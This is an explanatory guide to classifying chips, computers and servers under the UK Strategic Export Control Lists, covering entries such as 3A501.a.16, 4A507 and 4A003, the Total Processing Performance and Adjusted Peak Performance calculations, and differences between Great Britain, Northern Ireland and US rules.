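# Classifying chips and computers under the UK Strategic Export Control Lists

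## What the UK control lists are and how to read an entry

The UK Strategic Export Control Lists set out the goods, software and technology that need official permission, usually a licence, before anyone can export them from the United Kingdom. They cover weapons, other military equipment and dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. Chips and computers are mostly listed as dual-use because the same processor can reconstruct medical scans or simulate a warhead. The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), the government unit that licenses these exports, gathers the lists into one document, the consolidated list.

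Each coded paragraph of the lists is a control entry. The exporter is responsible for classifying an item, which means deciding which entry, if any, describes it. For physical goods, the exporter is generally the person or firm that holds the contract with the foreign customer and has the power to send the goods abroad. For software and technology, the exporter is whoever decides to transmit them, so a design house that emails chip layouts to an overseas factory is an exporter.

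Exporters must classify their own products, partly because many entries depend on design details that the manufacturer has and the ECJU does not. No official assigns each product a code beforehand. The law forbids the unlicensed export itself, so an exporter who never opened the list is in breach just as much as one who misread it. A supplier's data sheet, the government's online goods checker or the ECJU's advice service can help, but the exporter remains responsible for the classification. Penalties vary with the offence, and deliberate evasion can lead to prison. In 2025 the government raised the maximum fine for certain offences tried in the lower courts from £1,000 to £2,500, a change announced in *NTE 2025/13* (2025), one of the ECJU's numbered notices to exporters.

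### The law behind the consolidated list

The two most important pieces of legislation for chips and computers are the Export Control Order 2008, made under the Export Control Act 2002, and Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009, an EU regulation that the UK kept in its own law after leaving the EU ("assimilated" law). Schedule 2 of the Order is the military list, with codes that begin ML. Schedule 3 contains the UK's own dual-use controls, with codes that begin PL. Annex I of the Regulation is the main dual-use list and contains nearly all the entries for chips and computers.

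The consolidated list, the *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), reproduces these texts along with shorter lists for firearms, radioactive sources and instruments of torture. It carries a caution that the control text "has no force in law", so if the list and the legislation differ, the legislation governs. The edition of 16 December 2025 summarises the law in force on that date, and amendments due on 1 December 2026 have probably superseded parts of it. It omits sanctions against particular countries, so an unlisted item may still need permission for some destinations.

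### Great Britain and Northern Ireland

The assimilated regulation applies in England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland applies the EU's current regulation, (EU) 2021/821, which replaced the 2009 regulation in the EU. It does so because the Protocol on Ireland/Northern Ireland in the EU withdrawal agreement kept a set of EU rules on goods in force there, so that the land border with Ireland could stay open. Schedules 2 and 3 of the 2008 Order apply across the UK.

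An exporter in Belfast therefore uses the EU's Annex I, while an exporter in Bristol uses the assimilated version. The two lists share a system of codes and much of their wording, but they are updated on different days. The EU replaced its whole annex through a regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) dated 14 November 2025, which took effect the next day. Great Britain made its matching changes on 16 December, so for a month the same advanced chip had different codes in Belfast and Bristol.

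Licensing also differs. Exports from Northern Ireland to EU member states need no export licence under the terms of the *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)* (2026), a standing permission that exporters can register to use. A listed item going from Great Britain to the EU needs a licence, as it would for any other foreign destination.

### Reading 3A501.a.16

The entry for advanced chips is 3A501.a.16, and its code breaks down from left to right.

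The opening 3 is the category, in this case electronics. Annex I has ten categories, from Category 0 (nuclear materials) to Category 9 (aerospace and propulsion). Computers are in Category 4.

The letter A is the product group. Every category uses the same five groups: A for systems, equipment and components, B for test, inspection and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. A finished chip belongs in 3A, the machine that etches it in 3B, and the know-how for designing it in 3E.

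The number 501 identifies the entry within the group, and its first digit, the third character of the code, suggests where the control came from. Numbers starting with 0 usually come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use items. Numbers starting with 1, 2 or 3 usually come from similar groups concerned with missiles, nuclear supply, and chemical and biological weapons. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains that a 5 marks an emerging technology that these groups had not agreed to control.

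The sub-paragraphs come next. In 3A501, paragraph a. covers integrated circuits, and item 16 covers the advanced ones, identified partly by Total Processing Performance, a measure of computing speed weighted by the size of the numbers involved. The numbering starts at a.15, apparently because it continues from the older entry 3A001, whose list of integrated circuits stops at a.14. Some official notices omit the full stops and print the code as 3A501a16.

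A sub-paragraph of 3A501 has to be read together with the headings above it, because a limit in a heading applies to everything beneath it. Where a list of conditions follows "all of the following", an item must meet every one, and where it follows "any of the following", one is enough. Some entries also exclude whatever another entry already covers. For example, PL9013, as inserted by *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, began with chips built to work at very low temperatures, but only those "not controlled in 3A001.a.2."

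### Notes and quotation marks

Around the main text of an entry there are smaller pieces of text, and they can reverse the answer.

A Note changes the scope of an entry, often by excluding items. For example, entry ML1.a of the military list covers handguns, but a Note beneath it excludes those made before 1890. A Technical Note explains how to measure something or what a term means. The military list's definition of "digital computer", for example, requires a stored sequence of instructions that the user can modify. Under its Technical Note, replacing a fixed storage device counts as modification, but rewiring does not. An N.B. points to another entry. It does not control or release anything itself, but a reader who skips it can miss the entry that applies.

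Words in quotation marks have a special meaning, and all other words have their ordinary meaning. Words in double quotation marks, such as "technology", are defined in the general definitions, which apply throughout the list. Words in single quotation marks are defined in a nearby Technical Note, and that definition applies only to that entry. A definition of a term in double marks can itself contain a term in single marks. For example, Schedule 2 defines "technology" as specific 'information' necessary for the "development", "production" or "use" of goods or software, and a Technical Note then explains 'information', which includes blueprints, algorithms, source code and manuals.

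### Controlled parts inside other goods

The general notes before Category 0 in Annex I apply to every entry. One refers readers to the military list for anything designed or modified for military use. Another provides that used goods are controlled in the same way as new ones, so a second-hand accelerator has the same classification as a new one.

The note that causes the most difficulty covers an unlisted product that contains a controlled component. Without it, exporters could avoid the controls by putting controlled chips inside other goods. The product needs a licence if the controlled component is its "principal element" and someone could feasibly remove it or use it for other purposes. To decide whether the component is the principal element, the exporter weighs quantity, value and the technological know-how involved, along with any special circumstances of the sale.

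Suppose a firm sells a hospital scanner that contains one controlled processor card. The card is one of thousands of parts, accounts for perhaps 2% of the price, and is plainly not why the hospital wants the scanner, so it is very unlikely to be the principal element. If the firm instead sells a metal case with a power supply and eight of the same cards, for little more than the cards would cost alone, the cards are much more likely to be the principal element. The note sets no percentage, so between these two cases the exporter has to use judgement and be ready to defend it.

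The rule applies only when the product has no entry of its own. The case with eight cards may well have one, since entry 4A507 covers computers and related equipment containing advanced chips. The exporter should check that entry before considering principal elements.

### Technology and the word "required"

A company that makes a controlled chip has a large amount of information about it, including designs, models and manuals, and most of that information is harmless. To work out which documents are controlled, the exporter finds the entry in product group E that relates to the goods, then applies the General Technology Note, which also appears before Category 0.

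Technology is controlled if it is "required" for the development, production or use of the controlled goods. The list defines this as only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels", characteristics or functions. If a chip crosses the performance threshold because of the layout of its arithmetic units, the design files for those units are "required" technology. A drawing of the cardboard box it ships in is not, and the specification of a standard power connector probably isn't either. The design files for the circuits that move data between the arithmetic units are harder to classify, and an engineer will usually have to judge how much of the performance depends on those circuits.

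"Required" technology stays controlled even when it is also useful for goods outside the list. For example, if the company reuses the same arithmetic units in a small chip well below the threshold, the design files are still controlled.

The note exempts the minimum information a customer needs to install, operate, maintain or repair goods that are not on the list or that already have an export licence, with a few exceptions in fields far from computing. It also exempts information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application.

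### From PL codes to the 500 series

The UK first controlled advanced chips of this kind through its national list. *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) took effect on 1 April 2024 and added three entries to Schedule 3: PL9013 for electronics, including advanced chips; PL9014 for quantum computers and computers containing advanced chips; and PL9015 for additive manufacturing and certain materials technology. The UK had committed to these controls with like-minded countries, outside the usual consensus of the international groups.

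When the EU put similar controls into its own Annex I in November 2025, Northern Ireland acquired the new EU codes while the PL entries were still in force. The government then deleted all three PL entries and rewrote them as 500-series entries in the assimilated Annex I, with effect from 16 December 2025. Its explanatory memorandum, which Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual-use export control lists* quotes, gives one aim as to "avoid regulatory divergence between Great Britain and Northern Ireland". The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) matches the old codes to the new. The ones that concern chips and computers most directly are these:

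| Old code | New code | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| PL9013.a.1 | 3A501.a.15 | Chips for very low temperatures (cryogenic CMOS) |
| PL9013.a.4 | 3A501.a.16 | Advanced integrated circuits |
| PL9013.c.3 | 3D507 | Software to extract chip layout data (GDSII) |
| PL9013.d.2 | 3E505 | Technology for chips using gate-all-around transistors |
| PL9014.a.1 | 4A506 | Quantum computers |
| PL9014.a.2 | 4A507 | Computers and related equipment containing advanced chips |
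| None | 3A502.i | Assemblies containing user-configurable logic chips |

The table only helps with finding entries. The government had already changed the technical parameters of PL9013.a.4 in May 2025, so a classification from 2024 may be based on figures that no longer apply. The export consultancy Strong & Herd's *Notice to Exporters 2025/33* advises that items with PL9013, PL9014 or PL9015 codes need reclassifying against the new list. This is more work than changing the label in a stock system, but it is safer.

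### The amendments of late 2026

Less than a year later, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026), published on 23 October, gave advance warning of further proposed amendments to Schedule 2 and Annex I. Some adopt what the Wassenaar Arrangement and the other international groups agreed in 2025. Others update controls on advanced and emerging technologies, including semiconductor manufacturing equipment and advanced computing. The notice contains no thresholds or entry codes.

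Ministers laid the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2026 (SI 2026/1150) before Parliament on 3 November. They were due to come into force on 1 December 2026, "subject to parliamentary procedure", according to the 11 November update of *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (reproduced by Mr. Sanctions, 2026). That date has passed, so the regulations are probably now law in Great Britain, but the notice was written too early to be confirmation. Anyone classifying a chip or computer after that date should check on legislation.gov.uk that SI 2026/1150 is in force and compare its text with the December 2025 list, especially for 3A501 and 4A507.

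The same regulations make two changes that do not affect how a chip is classified. They revoke General Export Authorisation No 001, an older standing permission for dual-use exports, in Great Britain only. Exporters registered for it on 1 December may keep using it until 1 April 2027. The regulations also move Haiti and the Central African Republic between the parts of Schedule 4, which covers embargoed and other restricted destinations.

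The position is more certain for Northern Ireland. The EU's latest update, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, took effect on 20 November 2026, and according to the software company AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), it expanded the list of integrated circuits under 3A501. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) had reported in September that the additions would include some advanced computing chips and electronic assemblies. Great Britain copied the EU's codes in 2025 to keep the two lists aligned, so its new wording may well be close to the EU's, but exporters in Great Britain still have to read the British text.

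## Deciding whether a chip is controlled

Most processors and signal chips that need an export licence fall under one of two entries in Category 3. Entry 3A001.a, the older and longer one, covers chips with particular abilities, such as surviving radiation or digitising radio signals. Entry 3A501.a.16 covers any chip above a set computing speed, which in practice means large AI processors and a few graphics chips. An exporter has to check both, because a chip can fall under one without falling under the other. The thresholds in this section come from the UK government's *Dual-Use List* (2025), the part of the consolidated list dated 16 December 2025. The amendments due on 1 December 2026 may have changed some of them.

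### The tests in 3A001.a

The first test, item a.1, covers chips that the maker designed or rated to withstand at least one of three levels of radiation: a total dose of 5,000 gray, a dose rate of 5 million gray per second, or 5 × 10¹³ neutrons per square centimetre. A chip that survives in orbit is outside the item unless its maker designed or rated it to withstand one of these levels.

Item a.2 applies to most common kinds of chip, including microprocessors, microcontrollers, static memory and programmable logic, if they are rated to work at temperatures above 125°C, below −55°C, or across the whole range from −55°C to 125°C. A chip rated from −40°C to 125°C meets none of these conditions. Chips designed for civil cars or trains are exempt, which matters because parts near an engine are often rated above 125°C.

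Converters, which turn analogue signals into digital ones or the reverse, have more elaborate limits. For analogue-to-digital converters the limit depends on the resolution and on whether the chip also stores or processes the data. A chip is controlled if it takes more samples per second than the table shows, in millions:

| Resolution | Converter only (a.5.a) | Converter with storage or processing (a.14) |
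|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 bits | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 10 or 11 bits | 600 | 1,000 |
| 12 or 13 bits | 400 | 1,000 |
| 14 or 15 bits | 250 | 400 |
| 16 bits or more | 65 | 180 |

A 12-bit converter running at 500 million samples per second is over the limit on its own, but a radio chip that combines the same converter with a signal processor is under the limit in a.14. The resolution is the number of bits in the digital output, not the lower "effective" number given in many datasheets. Exporters add together the sample rates of a multi-channel converter's channels only if the chip can interleave them. Digital-to-analogue converters have separate limits in a.5.b, starting at 1,250 million updates per second for 12 bits or more.

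Field programmable logic devices are chips whose circuits the customer configures after buying them, and the best-known kind is the FPGA. Item a.7 covers those with more than 700 single-ended digital inputs and outputs, or with serial links that together carry 500 gigabits per second or more in one direction. The exporter calculates the second figure by multiplying the peak speed of one transceiver by the number of transceivers. A chip with sixteen transceivers at 32 gigabits per second reaches 512 and needs a licence, while one with sixteen at 28 reaches 448, which is below the serial-link threshold.

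Item a.10 applies when a manufacturer does not know what a custom chip does or whether the equipment it will go into is controlled. The chip is then listed if it has more than 1,500 terminals, a typical gate delay under 0.02 nanoseconds, or an operating frequency above 3 GHz. This mostly affects factories and packaging firms working from someone else's design, and they can usually get the missing information by asking the customer.

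The remaining items are narrower and include processors made from compound semiconductors instead of silicon, some optical chips, frequency synthesisers, and chips built for the fast Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing. Item a.9, on neural network chips, is the hardest to interpret and is easier to understand once the speed test has been explained.

### Total Processing Performance

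Entry 3A501.a.16 covers integrated circuits with one or more digital processing units and a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate computes A × B + C, the step that AI models repeat most. Datasheets count it as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is why the TPP formula includes a 2. For most chips, TPP is therefore the datasheet speed in TOPS or TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) multiplied by the bit length.

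The bit length is that of the widest input to the multiplication. If a chip multiplies 4-bit numbers by 16-bit numbers, the bit length is 16. It is also 16 if the chip multiplies 16-bit numbers and keeps the running total in 32 bits.

The Technical Notes also specify that the exporter must use the highest theoretical speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, even if benchmarks show a lower one. Where a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter calculates a TPP for each and takes the highest. The speed must also be the one for dense matrices. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a suitable pattern, and manufacturers often advertise the resulting "sparse" speed, which is often double the dense speed.

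Four Nvidia products show how this works. The speeds are commonly quoted dense figures. Exporters should check them against the current datasheet for the exact model, because versions of the same chip can differ a good deal.

| Product | Dense speed | Bit length | TPP | Against 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 TFLOPS | 16 | 4,992 | Below |
| L40S | 733 TFLOPS | 8 | 5,864 | Below |
| RTX 5090 | about 838 TFLOPS | 8 | about 6,700 | Above |
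| H100 (SXM version) | about 989 TFLOPS | 16 | about 15,800 | Above |

The L40S is the one to be careful with. Its sparse speed is 1,466 TFLOPS, and anyone who used that would get 11,728 and apply for a licence that the chip does not need. The RTX 5090 is a graphics card for gamers, but the entry has no exemption for consumer products, so its processor is listed along with the H100. (The card as a whole is an assembly containing a listed chip, which is a matter for entry 4A507.)

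The A100 raises a different problem, because the list's own worked example appears to contain a mistake. The UK government gives two ways for a chip to reach a TPP of 6,000: 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits. The second figure should be 375 TFLOPS, because 300 × 16 is only 4,800. The drafters may have borrowed the example from the American rules, where 4,800 has been the main threshold, and updated only the 8-bit figure. At 312 TFLOPS, the A100 exceeds the 16-bit speed in the example but is well below a TPP of 6,000. The threshold and formula ought to outweigh the example, so the A100 is most likely outside the entry, though an exporter who relies on this should know that the example suggests otherwise.

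There is also some doubt about what counts as a "processing unit", because the entry does not define the term. A graphics processor has some circuits for matrix multiplication and others for general arithmetic. Datasheets give a speed for each, and the TPPs above use only the matrix circuits. If the two are separate units whose TPPs have to be added, the general circuits of the L40S (about 92 TFLOPS at 32 bits) add some 2,900 and take it well past 6,000. The Technical Note relies on the manufacturer's highest claimed speed, which suggests using one headline figure, and that is probably the better reading. But there is also an instruction to add up the units, so for a chip this close to the threshold it is worth asking the ECJU.

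A similar question is whether several dies in one package count as one integrated circuit. A Note under 3A001.a counts "multichip" and three-dimensional circuits as integrated circuits. Entry 3A501.a does not repeat the Note, but it uses the same heading, "General purpose integrated circuits", and there is no obvious reason to read it differently. Two dies with a TPP of 3,500 each, sold as one packaged processor, should therefore count as 7,000.

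### How the threshold has changed

The threshold of 6,000 has not changed since the UK first controlled these chips, but the range of chips it covers has. Under *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, a chip was controlled only if it also had a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more to and from other chips, not counting volatile memory. Fast links matter when thousands of processors train one model together, so this condition separated data-centre chips from equally fast chips meant to work alone.

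The 2024 version also defined TPP differently, using the bit length of the longest input or output, whereas the present version uses only the inputs to the multiplication. The A100 can multiply 16-bit numbers and produce a 32-bit result, so on a literal reading its TPP in 2024 was 9,984 rather than 4,992. Its links to other A100s run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the old limit. A firm that classified the A100 as controlled in 2024 may therefore have been right at the time, but its classification may have been out of date a year later.

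The 2024 entry counted analogue computing units, at 8 times their speed in TOPS, but the current entry mentions only digital units.

In March 2025 the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/06* (2025) announced new technical parameters aimed at the high-end chips most suitable for AI training. When the change was about to take effect, the ECJU described it in *NTE 2025/13* as "administrative amendments", an odd description for a change that extended the control to more chips. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025), dated 20 May, contains today's formula and no transfer-rate condition, so it also covers fast chips with slow links, such as the RTX 5090. The 2024 entry did not cover that chip because its connection to the rest of the computer carries about 128 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, far below the required 600. The entry moved to the code 3A501.a.16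 in December 2025 with the same threshold and formula.

### The American threshold

The United States uses the same measure in its own entry, 3A090, but sets a lower threshold. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the entry into paragraphs a. and b. Paragraph a. then began at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with high performance for their area. The American rules have changed several times since, so a firm that needs the threshold should check the current regulations.

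On those figures, the A100 and the L40S are listed in the United States but not in Great Britain. The difference matters to British resellers because American controls still apply to many products after they leave the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes a rule in force since 19 November that covers re-exports as well as shipments from the United States. It requires a licence for listed chips going to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total (roughly 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China and certain other places.

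The American system also depends more on the buyer and destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text of the November rule, adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. An earlier rule, in the Federal Register (2026), set conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips to China, including independent performance testing in the United States. Under the UK list, a chip's classification is the same whoever buys it, though the customer and destination still affect whether the ECJU grants a licence.

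### Neural network chips

Item 3A001.a.9 reads, in full, "Neural network integrated circuits". It has no threshold, and the list does not put the phrase in quotation marks, as it does with defined terms, so the phrase has its ordinary meaning. Almost every new phone contains circuits for running neural networks. If a.9 means any chip made for that purpose, a small processor that recognises a spoken command needs a licence just as an H100 does.

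A narrower reading is that the item covers only chips whose circuits physically form a neural network, with hardware neurons and adjustable connections between them. It would then exclude a programmable processor that runs neural networks by multiplying matrices. *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* gives this reading some support. A Note in it listed "neural processors" and tensor processing units among the chips that the speed control then covered if they reached its thresholds. There was little point in setting a threshold for neural processors if a.9 already covered all of them at any speed.

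The argument isn't conclusive, because entries can overlap and the government dropped that Note in May 2025. An N.B. under a.9 now refers readers to 3A501.a.16 for chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more, but it doesn't exempt chips with a lower TPP. Elsewhere the lists use the words "not specified in" to prevent two entries from overlapping, but they don't use them here.

General-purpose graphics processors seem fairly unlikely to be controlled under a.9, since few engineers would call one a neural network integrated circuit. The status of a chip sold purely as a neural accelerator, with a TPP of perhaps 500, is much less certain, and its exporter should look for official guidance or ask the ECJU before assuming that it is not controlled. An analogue chip that stores a network's weights in its own circuits is the most likely of the three to be controlled under a.9, because it fits even the narrow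 reading. The speed control does not apply to it, since that control covers only digital units.

### Chips made for one piece of equipment, and wafers

Three Notes at the start of product group 3A can change the result. Note 1 gives some components the control status of the equipment they are specially designed for. Note 2 does the same for chips that are "unalterably programmed or designed for a specific function" in other equipment. For example, if a neural chip is permanently limited to recognising one wake-up phrase in an unlisted doorbell, Note 2 makes the chip unlisted too, however a.9 is interpreted. If the manufacturer cannot find out the equipment's control status, the chip must be assessed on its own.

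Neither Note applies to an advanced chip under 3A501.a.16. Note 2 covers only integrated circuits in 3A001.a.3 to a.9 and a.12 to a.14. Note 1 covers items "described in 3A001 or 3A002", and 3A501 is a separate entry. Note 1 does list "3A501.15" among its exceptions, presumably meaning the very-low-temperature chips in 3A501.a.15. An exporter could argue that this exception would be unnecessary unless the Note covered the rest of 3A501. The argument is weak, because the Note's opening words are clear and the reference, which omits the "a", looks like a drafting slip. A processor with a TPP of 7,000 therefore needs a licence when shipped as a chip, even if its maker designed it for a single model of hospital scanner.

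Note 3 concerns wafers, the discs of silicon on which factories make chips before cutting them apart. Once the function of the chips is fixed, the exporter assesses the wafer, finished or not, against 3A001.a and several other parts of 3A001. Note 3 also does not mention 3A501. A finished wafer of AI processors still contains complete integrated circuits in the ordinary sense, so it would be risky to assume it is unlisted. It is less clear whether a half-finished wafer is listed.

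### Design software and technology

Software for designing chips is mostly uncontrolled, even if the chip itself is listed. The general software entry, 3D001, covers microwave components, manufacturing equipment and other items, but not 3A001.a or 3A501.a.16. 3D006 is the most important entry for design software, and whether it applies depends on the type of transistor.

In a gate-all-around transistor (GAAFET), the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. This reduces leakage at very small sizes, and the most advanced factories have been adopting this design. 3D006 covers software specially designed for developing chips with these transistors, if it is also specially designed either to turn a description of how data moves through the circuit into the layout file a factory works from, or to optimise power or timing. A module written for a gate-all-around process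 clearly qualifies. Whether a general design suite that also handles older transistors qualifies depends on how broadly "specially designed" is interpreted. American controls are broader in places. For example, an entry in the Federal Register (2025) includes software for combining several dies in one package, with no condition about transistors.

Technology is more often controlled. Entry 3E001 covers what is "required" to develop or produce anything in 3A, including the chips in 3A501.a.16. Note 2 exempts technology only for chips in 3A001.a.3 to a.12 that are made on a process of 0.130 micrometres or coarser and have no more than three metal layers. Radiation-hardened chips are in 3A001.a.1, so their designs remain controlled even on an old process.

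Entry 3E002 can surprise firms that design processor cores and license them to others, because it applies even where the finished chip is unlisted. It covers technology for cores with an arithmetic unit at least 32 bits wide and any of these features:

- a vector unit designed to perform more than two calculations on floating-point vectors at once
- more than four floating-point results of 64 bits or more per cycle
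- more than eight 16-bit fixed-point multiply-accumulate results per cycle

A modern server core can produce eight 64-bit results per cycle, which meets the second condition. The third condition excludes integer-only formats. Technology for multimedia extensions is exempt, and so are cores made on a process of 0.130 micrometres or coarser with five or fewer metal layers.

Entry 3E505 covers technology for developing or producing any chip or device that uses gate-all-around transistors, whatever its performance. A simple microcontroller can therefore be unlisted as a product even though the files for making it with these transistors need a licence. The entry includes "process recipes", the settings for each manufacturing step, but not information for qualifying or maintaining the tools. The "required" test still applies, so a detailed layout of the transistors is very likely covered, but a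 high-level description of the same circuit may not be, because the circuit could also be built with older transistors.

The control entries are least consistent on process design kits, which a factory gives its customers so that their designs will work on its production line. Until December 2025 the UK's own controls on advanced-chip technology exempted these kits completely, as the UK government's May 2025 list shows. The replacement entry, 3E505, exempts a kit only if it contains no libraries implementing functions or technologies for items in 3A001 or 3A501. The similar exemption in 3E001 refers only to 3A001. A kit with ready-made blocks for an advanced AI processor is therefore controlled if it is for a gate-all-around process, but apparently exempt if it is for an older one and nothing in it relates to 3A001. A firm that decided before December 2025 that its kits were free to export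 should reassess them.

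## Deciding whether a computer or server is controlled

A computer can need an export licence because of a chip inside it (entry 4A507), its speed at high-precision arithmetic (4A003) or its encryption (5A002). An exporter has to check all three, because a server outside one entry often falls under another. The figures below again come from the December 2025 edition of the *UK Strategic Export Control List*.

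### Computers that contain an advanced chip

Entry 4A507 covers computers, "electronic assemblies" and components that contain at least one chip from 3A501.a.16, meaning a chip with a TPP of 6,000 or more. The entry has no threshold of its own, so it covers both a gaming PC with one RTX 5090 and a server with eight H100s. It also covers the graphics card when sold alone, because an electronic assembly is any set of connected components that performs a specific function, can be replaced as a unit and can normally be taken apart. Category 4 has no exemption for consumer products or personal use.

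The test applies to each chip separately. A server with eight L40S cards has far more computing power than the gaming PC, but each of its chips has a TPP of 5,864 on the likelier reading of the formula, so 4A507 does not cover the server. The entry also does not cover a server shipped with empty accelerator slots, though it does cover any H100 cards sent separately later.

Under Note 2 to 4A003, a computer built into a larger product takes that product's control status if the computer is essential to the product but is not its principal element. 4A507 has no such note, so a firm that builds an H100 server into a hospital scanner has to rely on the general rule about principal elements. If the firm later exports the same server as a spare part, the server is listed.

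### Adjusted Peak Performance

Entry 4A003.b covers digital computers with an Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) above 70 Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT). APP counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. Scientific simulations often need that precision, but AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a machine can have a very high Total Processing Performance (TPP) and a very low APP.

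The formula dates from a time when governments worried mainly about vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the previous formula inflated the scores of processors that were fast at short numbers, and 64-bit arithmetic better distinguished vector machines from other computers. The United States and Japan proposed the new measure to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2005, and its members accepted it unanimously.

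The exporter works out a rate R for each processor, in trillions of operations per second, and adds up the weighted rates:

R = 64-bit operations per cycle × clock frequency

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A combined multiply-add counts as two operations. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, and the exporter leaves out processors that only handle input, output or peripherals such as disks. As with TPP, the rate is the theoretical maximum, and the exporter must assume that operations are simultaneous if a manual or brochure for the computer claims it.

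The most useful guide to the calculation is the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). It has no legal force in the UK, but the UK formula is the same. The guide works through about fifteen machines. One of its simplest examples is a 2.6 GHz processor core that completes one multiply-add per cycle. The core's rate is 2.6 × 2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0052 TFLOPS, and multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT.

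Manufacturers have often already calculated the APP of ordinary processors. Intel publishes values for its processors and AMD (2026) for its EPYC server range, both without warranty. The highest EPYC value is 5.391 WT, for the 9965, so a server with two of them has an APP of about 10.8 WT, far below the limit.

A published figure is still worth checking against the formula. AMD's table lists an APP of 0.5146 WT for the EPYC 7742, which has 64 cores, and 1.0445 WT for the 7302, which has 16. The formula gives 1.0445 WT for the 7742 (64 cores × 16 operations × 3.4 GHz × 0.3 ÷ 1,000), so the values are apparently in the wrong rows. Both are far below 70 WT, so the error makes no difference here.

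### Which processors to add together

The exporter adds up all the processors on one die. The total also includes processors that are specially designed to be combined, run simultaneously and share memory. Processors share memory if any of them can reach any memory location in the system through hardware alone. The exporter does not add together processors joined by a local area network, by shared input/output connections or by any link that relies on software.

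This makes a large difference for clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of an SGI Altix 4700 with 10,240 processors in 20 nodes, connected by InfiniBand and Ethernet. Its APP was 0.983 WT, the same as that of a single 512-processor node. Similarly, a supercomputer made of a thousand ordinary EPYC servers on a standard network can have an APP of 10.8 WT.

The American guide treats clusters on proprietary networks differently and adds up all their nodes. It relied on a note whose second part covered separate memory and processor combinations joined by specially designed hardware. The UK's Note 6 has only the first part, which covers shared memory. UK exporters should therefore be wary of copying the guide's result for a machine such as the Cray XT3, whose thousands of processors each had their own memory. The UK wording supports a good argument for not adding them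 up.

Whether the performance of processors inside a server must be added together also depends on how they are connected. The guide lists PCI, the standard family of expansion card slots, among the connections that do not require this, but its example of a server with coprocessors on a specialised bus includes everything in the total. Eight accelerators that communicate only through standard slots may therefore be counted separately, while eight joined by fast dedicated links probably count as one machine.

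Some manufacturers sell computers with part of their speed locked until the customer pays more. Under the guide, the adjusted peak performance (APP) of these computers is calculated as shipped, provided that only the manufacturer or its agent can unlock the rest. It is recalculated after the upgrade.

### The eight-A100 server

The weighting can make a large difference, as it does for a server with eight A100s. The A100's TPP is 4,992, so 4A507 most likely does not apply and control depends on the server's APP. NVIDIA lists the chip's 64-bit speed as 9.7 TFLOPS for its general circuits and 19.5 TFLOPS for its Tensor Cores, the circuits for matrix multiplication. The APP calculation uses the higher rate, which gives 156 TFLOPS for eight chips before weighting.

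The eight chips almost certainly count together. NVIDIA (2020) advertises the connections on its eight-A100 board as making the node work "as a single gigantic GPU", and the chips can read each other's memory over those connections. Their combined APP is 140 WT if the A100 is a vector processor, which is above the limit of 70 WT, and 47 WT if it isn't, which is below the limit.

Note 7 to the formula defines a vector processor as one with built-in instructions that perform multiple calculations at once on rows of 64-bit or larger numbers, at least two vector units, and at least eight vector registers of at least 64 elements each. A register is a small store inside the processor for the numbers it is working on. Graphics processors are similar in that they also apply one instruction to many numbers, but the A100 does so in groups of 32. A register that holds one number for each member of a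 group therefore has 32 elements, half the number the definition requires.

The American guide also supports a weight of 0.3. It does not class the multimedia extensions in common processors as vector processors, and it gives a weight of 0.3 to an imaginary coprocessor with 64 arithmetic engines working in parallel, the nearest thing in 2006 to a modern accelerator. But the guide assumes that this coprocessor has no vector capability, so the example doesn't settle the question. The better figure for the A100 is probably 47 WT, which puts the server outside 4A003.b. The case for 0.3 is weaker for AMD's Instinct accelerators, which work in groups of 64.

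Two other ways of counting give totals very close to the 70 WT limit. Using the general circuits alone gives 69.8 WT at a weight of 0.9, and the server's main processors could take the total over 70. Adding the general circuits to the Tensor Cores gives 70.1 WT even at a weight of 0.3. The first method looks wrong because the exporter must use the maximum rate, and the second because, under the guide, different kinds of circuit are added only where a program can effectively use them together. Still, a firm that plans to export these servers without a licence should ask the manufacturer which weight and rate it uses, and keep the reply.

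### Newer AI servers

For most newer AI servers, the vector question makes no difference. The table uses the 64-bit speeds NVIDIA publishes for its current eight-GPU boards and for the H100 and H200 versions. It leaves out the server's main processors, which add only a few WT.

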